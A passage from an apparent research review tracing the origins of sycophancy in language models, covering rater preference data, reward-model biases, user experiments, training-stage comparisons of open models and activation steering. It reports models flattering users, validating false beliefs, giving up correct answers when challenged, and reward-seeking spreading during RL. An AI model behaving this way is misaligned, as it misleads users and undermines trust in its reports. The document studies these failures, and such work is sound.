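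An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how this could happen. Each attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking or relies on skills specific to that task. Reward-seeking starts out rare but scores higher, so it spreads for as long as its advantage lasts. Meanwhile, the task-specific skills improve and may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. Adding environments favors reward-seeking if it carries over from one environment to the others and the task-specific skills mostly don't. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more environments it needed to become common before the task-specific skills caught up.

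*Physics of RL* notes that much of its argument applies to any pattern of reasoning that increases reward in a large enough part of training. Flattery may qualify, although a stock compliment takes little reasoning. Praise can please a rater judging a poem, a business plan or code, whereas knowing how to fix a spreadsheet formula helps with very few prompts. If flattery does qualify, preference training on a wide range of prompts could amplify it more than the prompt-by-prompt formula implies, even if it starts out rare.

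This is an extrapolation. The toy model assumes that transfer between environments adds up and that each attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and its author warns against taking the details too seriously. Reward-seeking also doesn't always grow in practice. Apollo Research and OpenAI had found that it increased during the training of one OpenAI model, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, couldn't reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model trained with rewards that a program can check. Neither result tests the prediction about variety. A direct test for flattery would be to train copies of one model on the same number of comparisons, using few kinds of prompt for some copies and many for others, and then compare how often they flatter on a kind that none of them had trained on.

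## Evidence from people: what raters reward and whether it misleads them

Until 2023, the claim that raters teach models to be sycophantic was mostly a conjecture. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested it against choices that raters had already made. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of the HH-RLHF data and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, polite or assertive. They then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the probability that the rater had chosen a response, holding the other features constant. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

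No feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. That advantage is small, but training can amplify it. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, and truthfulness also helped. In some versions of the analysis, assertiveness predicted choices better than agreement did. The instructions to GPT-4 described assertive responses as confident, commanding or forceful, possibly at the expense of nuance, so this feature is fairly close to "certainly".

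The regression controls only for the features on its list, so agreeable responses may also have been better in ways that GPT-4 didn't label. The list includes politeness, friendliness and empathy but not compliments, so the analysis can't show whether compliments such as "Great question" win approval.

### Validation in preference data

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to flattery, which they call social sycophancy: excessively protecting a user's self-image. They compared preferred and rejected responses on three forms of it. Validation means endorsing the user's emotions or perspective, as in "You're right to feel this way". Indirectness means hedging or making vague suggestions instead of clear guidance. Framing means accepting the user's premises without question.

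In responses to 1,445 requests for advice from three preference datasets, validation appeared in 38% of preferred responses and 33% of rejected ones, and indirectness appeared in 58% and 54%. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, validation appeared in 5% of preferred responses and 4% of rejected ones, and indirectness appeared in 47% and 41%. These differences were statistically significant, but framing did not differ significantly in either sample.

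*ELEPHANT* concludes that preference training rewards social sycophancy, but the differences are small, and comparing averages doesn't control for other features of the responses. The preferred responses were also slightly more indirect, hedging a little more, so raters may not always prefer confident wording. They may like firm answers to factual questions but gentle answers to personal ones.

Validation isn't always a fault, since some users are right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore sorted responses by whether the user's claim deserved agreement. A language model labelled the validity of each claim and placed each response on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. (Its judgments about inappropriate agreement matched people's on about 92% of test items.) The team then took the share of comparisons in which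 the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

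The most common outcome in all three datasets was a tie. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because raters generally prefer agreement. They also point out that if a dataset contains many valid claims, raters could reward agreement for good reasons and a model could still learn to associate agreeing with reward. The model would then agree with false claims as a side effect of being rewarded for warranted agreement, which could happen without misleading any rater.

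The last row of the table is the most relevant to deception, and its results are inconsistent across datasets. Chatbot Arena is an open platform where users vote on answers to their own prompts. The HH-RLHF raters were crowd-workers who chose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The large gap in Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a rater's own false beliefs matter more when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. But the datasets also differ in their topics, the models that produced the responses and the instructions to raters, so the pattern is only suggestive. If the conjecture is right, it is evidence against deception in these cases.

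Even a real preference among raters may explain little of a finished model's sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that in three families of open models, most of the sycophancy measured by tests including ELEPHANT was already present by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Choosing between a correction and a convincing falsehood

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They had a model generate 4,096 sycophantic responses to each prompt and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The selected responses were deliberately persuasive falsehoods, unlike the ordinary responses in preference data. Each competed with a response that corrected the user, either with or without explaining why the user was wrong.

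The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with explanations above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd-workers to choose between the sycophantic response and the correction with an explanation, and collected five judgments per pair. The crowd-workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and the experimenters barred them from using the internet or other fact-checking tools. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

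That pattern is some evidence that falsehoods win approval partly because raters fail to recognise them. If the crowd-workers had simply liked responses that supported the user, the difficulty of the misconception should have mattered much less. However, the difficulty levels came from the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true, not from a test of what the crowd-workers knew. The sycophantic responses to hard misconceptions may also have been better written, and some crowd-workers may already have believed the misconception. The experiment also tested whole arguments, so it can't show how much any one phrase contributed.

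Sharma and colleagues compared Claude 2's reward model with a hypothetical one that always scores truthful responses highest. They used each to pick the best of 4,096 responses from a model prompted to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's reward model and about 25% of the time with the hypothetical one. The hypothetical model is like a rater who knows every answer and cares only about truth. Real raters who knew every answer might still reward some pleasant falsehoods, so the 50-point difference doesn't measure how much informing raters would reduce sycophancy.

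On more ordinary prompts, the same reward model had mixed effects. Using it to choose among 32 responses made models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. But during reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such misattributions and to give kinder feedback on writing that the user claimed to like. The selection claim therefore holds for some forms of sycophancy under some training conditions, but the reward model sometimes selected against sycophancy.

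### Confidence and agreement in reward models

The clearest evidence on confident wording comes from reward models, because experimenters can change the wording without changing the answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test in which one response in each pair is known to be better. They added a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to the end of each response, along with a prompt explaining the scale. They gave the modified responses to a conventional reward model and to a model trained with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model.

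When two responses differed only in their number, both models consistently favoured the one with the higher number, whether the responses were good or bad. When the experimenters gave the better response a low number and the worse one a high number, the models chose the worse response much more often than they had without numbers.

Leng and colleagues also trained the reward model further, to favour high confidence scores on better responses and low scores on worse ones, and then used it in RLHF to test whether this bias affects training. On a set of school mathematics problems, this reduced one model's expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary RLHF. Another version of the experiment used the same prompts about confidence but kept the original reward model, and its calibration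 was worse. So the reward model's bias seems to contribute to overconfidence.

It is less clear that the reward models' bias toward high confidence scores came from raters preferring confident answers. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally contain no such scores. Few raters can have chosen between "Confidence: 9" and "Confidence: 2", so the reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps confident prose or associations learned in pretraining. A model that learns to state high numbers may therefore be rewarded for something raters never judged.

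Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested wording closer to ordinary speech. They gave five reward models two versions of each answer to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, one stated directly and one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Ideally, a reward model would favour the direct version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one. All five favoured the direct version even when the answer was wrong. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

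Fein and colleagues largely corrected this bias by finding the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removing that component. Afterwards, the reward models scored direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged wording higher where they had not. The internal activity apparently carried some information about whether an answer was right, which the general penalty on hedging had masked.

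Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model had ranked the right answer first when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The best of the five reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% of cases, and the oldest did so in 63%. Removing the corresponding direction from the models' activity couldn't reduce this error without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

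This test is roughly like giving a rater the answer in advance. Each reward model could identify the right answer and still often rewarded agreement with the wrong one, so a lack of information about the answer can't fully explain the reward. But a reward model isn't a rater, and its scores may reflect a crude association between agreement and approval that no informed person would endorse.

Reward models also don't always learn from people. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma judged responses using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those judgments still gave sycophancy a positive weight, so sycophancy could earn a reward without a human rater's approval. Adding a penalty for sycophancy made trained models' feedback depend much less on whether the user claimed to like a text.

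A compliment might also raise an answer's reward by making it slightly longer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that reward models' scores have correlated with length, independently of quality, since RLHF was first used on language models. However, Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models penalise verbose answers, probably because their developers overcorrected for this bias. To show that the compliment itself earns the reward, an experimenter would have to compare it with other opening sentences of the same length.

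### What sycophantic assistants do to their users

Ratings show what people like, while other experiments measure how sycophancy affects their beliefs and decisions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges had blamed the person asking for advice. They then read an AI response that either endorsed that person's actions or agreed with the judges, and answered questions from that person's point of view. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not.

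| Outcome, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Written conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants also rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality in both experiments, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total.

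The experimenters assigned people to conditions at random, so the difference in the assistants caused these effects. But the assistants differed in more than a phrase. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective, which might explain why participants became less willing to make repairs. The experiment with written conflicts can reveal a false belief better than the one with live chats, because an independent verdict went against the person asking. Nobody else heard the story in the live chats, so we can't tell whether participants who felt more in the right were wrong.

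A task with a checkable outcome avoids this difficulty. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) observed novices using an assistant to find bugs in machine-learning code. A highly sycophantic assistant could reinforce their misconceptions and lead them to rely on it too much, and they performed poorly on the task. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the signs of sycophancy, which makes it less likely that they were discounting it.

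Experiments on opinions and decisions are less consistent. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rathje and others as evidence that sycophantic AI makes people's attitudes more extreme and increases their overconfidence. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further towards what they were already inclined to do, using 1,500 participants and 30 decision settings. The advice was sycophantic, but it brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

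Conlon and Schwardmann think their participants extracted useful information from the advice and corrected for its sycophancy on average, but still reacted to extra sycophancy. For example, someone who expects an assistant to lean their way by a certain amount can subtract that amount, but will be too encouraged by an answer that leans further than usual. This user adjusts like the reader of a less reliable "certainly", but imperfectly. This matters for preference training because raters compare responses, so a rater who distrusts flattery in general could still be swayed by the more flattering of two answers.

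These experiments vary how far the assistant sides with the user, which is different from how confidently it words an answer. Pulford and colleagues' experiments on the confidence heuristic are relevant to wording, but they tested people with a common interest rather than chatbots.

### Whether the reward depends on the mistake

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same responses made people more convinced that they were right and earned higher ratings for quality. But people may have rated the responses highly because they enjoyed the support for its own sake, with the change in belief as a by-product, so the experiments don't establish that the responses earned their ratings by misleading people. The participants were also evaluating a single assistant as its users, whereas raters choose between responses that will train a model.

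A small change to the first experiment could separate these explanations. After reading the AI's response, half the participants would learn that most human judges had blamed the person asking, and everyone would then rate the response. If informed participants still rated the sycophantic response higher, the difference would have to come from something else, such as warmth or loyalty.

Sharma and colleagues' crowd-worker experiment could be extended to make a similar comparison for factual claims. The original experiment kept crowd-workers from checking anything, to imitate raters who judge answers outside their expertise. Adding a second group with the correct answer, or with internet access and enough time to use it, would show how much of the preference for falsehoods comes from being unable to check. The analyses of existing preference data can't supply this comparison. Bhattacharjee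 and colleagues know which claims were invalid, but not what the raters believed when they chose. Wen and colleagues used human evaluations to study a related question, whether RLHF training makes a model's errors harder for people to spot.

None of these studies ran the most direct test for "certainly" or "Great question", which is to give informed and uninformed raters responses that differ only in the phrase. For "Great question", the informed raters would need to know how often the model gives the same compliment to poor questions.

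## Evidence from comparing the same model at successive stages of training

Raters' choices show what training rewards, but not when a model acquired a habit. To find out when, researchers can give the same test to the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning and the model after preference training, since some developers of open models release a checkpoint from each phase.

Early tests conflicted on whether base models tend to agree with the user. Perez and colleagues found this tendency in their base models, and according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, RLHF neither increased nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues also found it in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, and more of it after instruction tuning, a form of SFT. But nostalgebraist couldn't reproduce it in OpenAI's base models, and only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned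 models clearly agreed with the user.

### Three model families at every stage

Yang and colleagues ran three tests on the checkpoints of three small open models: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. In SycEval, a user insists on a particular wrong answer to a mathematical or medical question, sometimes citing an invented paper. The score is the share of correct answers that the model changes to incorrect ones. In the opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their beliefs, then ask which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral. The ELEPHANT score averages several rates at which the model validates the user, responds indirectly or accepts the user's framing.

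| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
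| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the model after SFT scored at least 92% as high as the model after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

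The 92% figure somewhat overstates how much of the tendency to agree was present after SFT, because a model with no such tendency would still score 50% on the opinion test. Measured as the excess over 50%, Tülu 3's agreement after SFT was 83% of its level after preference training, and OLMo 3's was only 68% of the level in its released model.

Most of OLMo 3's remaining rise came after preference training. Its opinion score went from 81.8% to 93.5% in the last phase, reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Yang and colleagues don't explain this rise, and the ELEPHANT score fell slightly over the same phase. Anyone who compared only the SFT model with the released one would wrongly attribute the whole increase of 13.9 points to preference training.

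Preference training also had some larger effects that the averages don't show. One part of ELEPHANT uses posts by people whom the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong. On these posts, preference training raised the rate of indirect answers from 66% to 84% in OLMo 3 and from 67% to 83% in Tülu 3, but slightly lowered it in SmolLM3. The summary score doesn't include this measure.

The base models' scores are harder to interpret. They are higher on SycEval than the scores after SFT, but the prompt may be partly responsible. In the transcript given to the base model, the user objects to the first answer and names a different one, followed by the words "Revised Answer:". A good text predictor would often fill in the answer just named, even if it had no general tendency to give in to objections.

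The fall in SycEval scores at SFT also combines two opposite changes. In all three families, SFT made models less likely to abandon correct answers in mathematics and more likely to abandon them in medicine. For Tülu 3, the rate fell from 55% to 28% in mathematics and rose from 61% to 80% in medicine. Perhaps a model that has learned to work through a mathematics problem can recheck its answer, but cannot check a medical fact in the same way.

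### Separating influence from firmness

A model changes its answer only if the user's influence outweighs the model's initial preference for that answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* measures the two separately in 13 checkpoints from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). It records the probability the model gives each answer letter on multiple-choice questions, with and without an added claim.

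Suppose the right answer is C, and a model gives C a probability of 80% and B a probability of 10%. The odds of C against B are 8 to 1. The paper calls the natural logarithm of these odds the gap, which here is 2.1. The experimenter then puts "I think the answer is B" before the question, and the probabilities become 40% for C and 50% for B. The gap falls to −0.2. The push is how much the claim reduces the gap, here 2.3. Because the push is larger than the original gap, the model's answer changes to B, which the paper calls a flip.

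Another model might start with 98% for C and 1% for B, a gap of 4.6. The same push of 2.3 divides its odds of C over B by ten, from 98:1 to 9.8:1, so it still answers C. Counting changed answers would make this model look more resistant, even though the claim shifted both models by the same amount.

Later training made models much firmer in their answers, multiplying the typical lead of the chosen answer over the runner-up by two to twenty, depending on the lineage and question set. The lead grew at every stage in OLMo 2, but only during SFT and preference training in Tülu 3. Accuracy improved much less. The released models typically gave their chosen letter a probability of at least 89%, but they were right only 57–71% of the time on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

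Firmness is the probability a model gives to an answer letter, and it can differ from how confident the model's wording is. A model could give C a probability of 99% and write "it may be C", or write "certainly" before a letter it would choose only half the time. If a model's wording followed its probabilities, greater firmness would make "certainly" more common in wrong answers, but none of these studies tests that link or counts confident phrases at each stage.

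De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, made a similar separation in 56 models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They too found that later training mainly makes models firmer. It could make small models less robust against flips, whereas large ones usually became more robust.

### Deference to a claim in the prompt

Every base model in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* moved towards a claim placed before the question, and further for some speakers than for others. For example, a professor had more influence than a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insisted had more influence than one who hedged. The paper compared ten such pairs of claims in each base model and its released descendants, on four sets of questions. The difference had the same direction in the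 base model and its descendant in 196 of 200 cases.

Much of this effect has nothing to do with trust. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it raises the probability of B at least half as much as a professor's endorsement does. In base models, the unreliable stranger had about as much influence as this sentence. A professor's claim or the user's own opinion added about one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

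Later training increased the differences in some models. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, the professor and the user had two to four units more influence than a bare mention. In Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3, which share a base model, their influence stayed about the same. Tests on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with up to 72 billion found similar effects.

A base model's deference to a stated answer doesn't look much like flattery. In human text, a stated answer is evidence about the right answer, especially if it comes from an expert, so a model that predicts text should take it into account. In a study by De Marez and colleagues, claims that endorsed a wrong answer overturned 17–55% of right answers, and an expert's claim was the most effective. Prompts in which users only gave their status, such as being a professor, overturned fewer than 1%. The models,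 most of which had been through later training, were responding to the endorsement and not simply to the user's status.

### Giving way when challenged

The pattern is different in conversation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* tested models by replying to their correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. On MMLU, base models mostly kept their answers. Except for Qwen2.5's less firm answers, they abandoned at most 20% of their answers at each level of firmness, and almost none of their firmest. OLMo 2's base model is missing from this test because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

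The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers, and Llama 3.1 abandoned nearly all of them. The models also abandoned between 6% and 52% of their firmest answers. They were already abandoning answers after SFT. Tülu 3 did so most often after SFT and less often after preference training, while OLMo 2 did so more often at each successive stage.

When the user replied "I think the answer is B", models that had been through later training switched to the named answer in 61–100% of cases overall. Firmer first answers were usually only slightly less likely to change, and OLMo 2 switched on every one of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining. The paper describes this as compliance, because a model that treated the reply as evidence should switch less often when it started out surer. Qwen2.5's released model did switch less often when surer, changing only about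 a quarter of its firmest answers. Base models also switched to a named answer, and Llama 3.1's did so about half the time, however firm its first answer had been.

All these results come from the single letter a model gives as its answer. A model that could reason before answering might resist either more often or less often.

### Why the 2026 studies disagree

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested base and released models from five families with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument and a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. Four of the five base models rarely followed the cues. In OLMo 2, cues overturned 5.3% of the base model's correct answers, but 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, a larger change than at any later stage.

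*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* suggests that the two sets of results are compatible, because Gupta and colleagues counted flips and could have missed an existing push. This can't fully explain the difference, because the papers also disagree about flips. When the prompt includes a claim, one paper finds that firmer released models flip less often than their base models, and the other finds that they flip far more often.

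A more likely cause is that some of Gupta and colleagues' base models weren't really answering the questions. A model that always gives the same letter will get about a quarter of four-option questions right and never change its answer in response to a cue, so it will look perfectly resistant. This would also explain why the base models produced so few usable cases, such as 1,437 for Mistral's base model against 11,290 for its released version. On one small set of questions, four different base models each recorded exactly 81 cases of resistance and no flips, as one would expect if all four were repeating a letter. Yang and colleagues saw base models do almost exactly this when asked for one-word moral verdicts. By contrast, the base models in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* got 56–71% of the MMLU questions right, so their answers clearly depended on the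 questions.

Gupta and colleagues' main comparison uses raw counts, which also exaggerates the difference between the models because Mistral's base model had far fewer usable cases than its released version. The base model flipped 1.7% as many times as the released version. As a share of usable cases, it flipped 6.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the released version, so its rate was about 13% as high. The difference is still large, but some of it may come from repeated letters.

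The studies disagree about the effect of preference training on OLMo 3. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, took 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly and followed each answer with one of 11 challenges. OLMo 3 gave way 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues' SycEval score for the same two checkpoints rose by only 3.3 points. But their rebuttals always named a wrong answer, and the SFT model already gave way to 60.5% of them, which left less room for an increase than milder challenges would. The 3.3-point rise also combines an increase of nearly 7 points in mathematics with a fall in medicine.

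The results for Tülu 3 are more consistent. Blank and colleagues found that giving way fell slightly after preference training, and it also fell in Yang and colleagues' test and the "Are you sure?" test. Preference training therefore has no fixed effect on giving way. The effect depends on the preference data, which Blank and colleagues varied in later training experiments. They tested no base models, so their results can't show how much of the habit existed before SFT.

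One apparent conflict is probably a misunderstanding. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, as finding that small base models abandon answers about half the time under a bare challenge (40.7% for a Gemma 3 model and 51.7% for a Llama 3.2 model). However, Genadi and colleagues use "base" for a model whose internal activity they haven't altered, and the sample replies, such as "You're right to question me!", read like those of a chat assistant. Their paper doesn't compare training stages, so it is weak evidence about models that have only been pretrained.

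### Inherited, amplified or newly installed

Different sycophantic habits develop differently during training, so a single verdict on sycophancy would be misleading. In this table, the opinion percentages come from Yang and colleagues' opinion test, and the validation and premise percentages come from their version of ELEPHANT's open-ended advice questions.

| Habit | Base models | After SFT | After preference training | Verdict |
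|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferring to a claim in the prompt | Present in all | Present | Present, and stronger in some released models | Inherited, sometimes amplified |
| Siding with the user's opinions | 71–72% | 80–92% | 82–92% | Partly inherited, amplified mainly before preference training |
| Accepting the user's premises | 80–86% | 90–96% | 81–96% | Inherited |
| Validating the user's feelings | 22–30% | 65–84% | 61–90% | Amplified, mainly by SFT |
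| Giving way to "Are you sure?" | Rare | Common | Higher in OLMo 2, lower in Tülu 3 | Newly installed by SFT |
| Opening compliments | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |
| Confident wording | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

Validation is the closest of these behaviors to a compliment. People who answered the same advice questions validated the asker 19% of the time. The base models did so only a little more often, as one would expect of text predictors, but after SFT the models did so three to four times as often as people. The base figures are uncertain because many of the replies were incoherent. Among the coherent replies, the rates were 37–47%, which would mean that more of the habit came from pretraining, and that later training amplified it less, than the table suggests. Sympathy with someone's feelings is also different from praise for their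 question, so the habit of saying "Great question" could have arisen differently.

The only measure in these studies related to confident wording is ELEPHANT's rate of indirect, hedging answers to the advice questions. This rate rose from 20–35% in base models to 87–90% after SFT. Later training evidently doesn't make models more direct about everything, but it may still make them more assertive about facts.

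The verdict on giving way to a bare challenge is the least secure in one respect. Base models abandon some of their less certain answers, and RLHF can make a minority habit the norm, so the low rate in base models doesn't by itself rule out that reward amplified the habit. The timing is stronger evidence, because the habit is already common after SFT, when the model has learned to imitate fixed answers but nobody has yet scored its own.

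Base models already show deference and agreement with opinions, which fits the exaptation thesis's claim about origin reasonably well. But most of these habits increase the most before preference training, when raters' approval of the model's own answers can't be the cause.

### Who wrote the training data

Raters may still have influenced these open models earlier. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models generated a sizable portion of the open models' SFT data. Those frontier models had already been through preference training. Suppose raters rewarded one company's chatbot for validating users, and another developer then used that chatbot to write example answers for training its own model. The developer's model would learn to validate users during SFT, before any preference training of its own, but partly because raters had liked validation in the first chatbot.

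This affects function as well as origin. SFT favours validation in the second model only because it matches the example answers. On Millikan's theory, however, copies can inherit the function of the original, so if raters' approval explains why the first chatbot produced the phrases, the second model's copies might also have the function of winning approval. Counting sycophantic answers at each stage can't show whether they do, or whether raters were the original cause, since the frontier models could have learned validation from example answers that people wrote.

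The same problem can affect pretraining. Qwen2.5 was the only base model in Gupta and colleagues' study that followed cues readily, and it flipped even more often than its released version. They note that its developers used earlier Qwen chat models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, but they couldn't test whether this caused the difference. PaLM dates from early 2022, before chatbot output was common on the web, so the agreement that Wei and colleagues found in its base models more likely came from human writing.

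Even the preference phases in these studies provide little evidence about human raters. Blank and colleagues report that for about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers treated a large model's response as better than a small model's, and that GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest. An AI judge also ranked the responses for Tülu 3, and SmolLM3's preference data are a version of Tülu 3's. Yang and colleagues therefore found a modest effect of training on these artificial preferences, and training on human raters' preferences might have had a larger or smaller effect.

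To isolate the raters' contribution, a developer would have to start with a base model trained on text from before chatbots, fine-tune it on human-written answers, and then train it on human preference comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues' original procedure was close to this, but none of the 2026 studies tested checkpoints from it.

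## Evidence from inside the model: whether the same machinery is reused

If preference training co-opted a habit that models already had, sycophancy should rely on structures that formed in pretraining. If raters' approval created the habit from scratch, new structures should appear during preference training. Counting sycophantic answers can't distinguish these possibilities, because a base model may have the machinery for flattery but rarely use it.

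A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, and moving the activations in that direction strengthens the trait in the model's output. Researchers can look for a sycophancy direction in several checkpoints of one model and compare the results.

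### Extracting a direction and testing it

Yang and colleagues did this for the three open model families whose behaviour they had tested. They took 450 items from Perez and colleagues' opinion test, with the two possible answers labelled A and B. They ran the model on each item twice, once with the letter that agreed with the user already filled in and once with the other letter, and recorded the activations at that letter. The direction is the average difference:

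$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{450}\sum_{i=1}^{450}\big[\mathbf{a}(p_i, c_i^{+}) - \mathbf{a}(p_i, c_i^{-})\big].$$

Here a(p, c) stands for the activations at answer c to prompt p, and c⁺ and c⁻ are the agreeing and disagreeing letters. Both runs use the same prompt, so subtraction removes most of the prompt's contribution. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half the items, which keeps the direction from encoding a preference for one letter.

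The model might not use this average difference, so Yang and colleagues tested the direction by steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. They used 20 new prompts, including one from a user who said they hike without a map because moss always grows on the north side of trees. A judge model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the direction at layer 15 raised the average score from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3, from 21.5 to 48.5 in Tülu 3 and from 27.2 to 34.5 in OLMo 3, and the text stayed coherent. Averaged over three random directions of the same size, the change was 4 points or less in each model, though individual random directions moved the score by up to 7.

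On two-choice questions, strong steering made the models more likely to choose "Agree", even when siding with the user meant choosing "Disagree". The direction may therefore partly encode saying yes, whatever the user believes.

Researchers commonly compare checkpoints either by measuring the cosine of the angle between their directions or by extracting a direction from one checkpoint and steering another with it. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

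### Sycophancy vectors during pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) used both methods on 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to be sycophantic, so the researchers described a sycophantic character called Alex and let the model continue a text about what Alex would do. They did the same for a character with the opposite trait. After discarding incoherent or out-of-character continuations, they took the difference between the average activations for the two characters, which they call a persona vector. They made one each for sycophantic, evil, impolite and humorous characters.

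Persona vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, although the humorous one barely worked even at the end. They may have formed earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, and the similarity then rose steadily. The sycophantic vector changed less than the others. Early vectors also steered the released model, though later ones did so more strongly. Another open model, Apertus 8B, showed broadly the same pattern.

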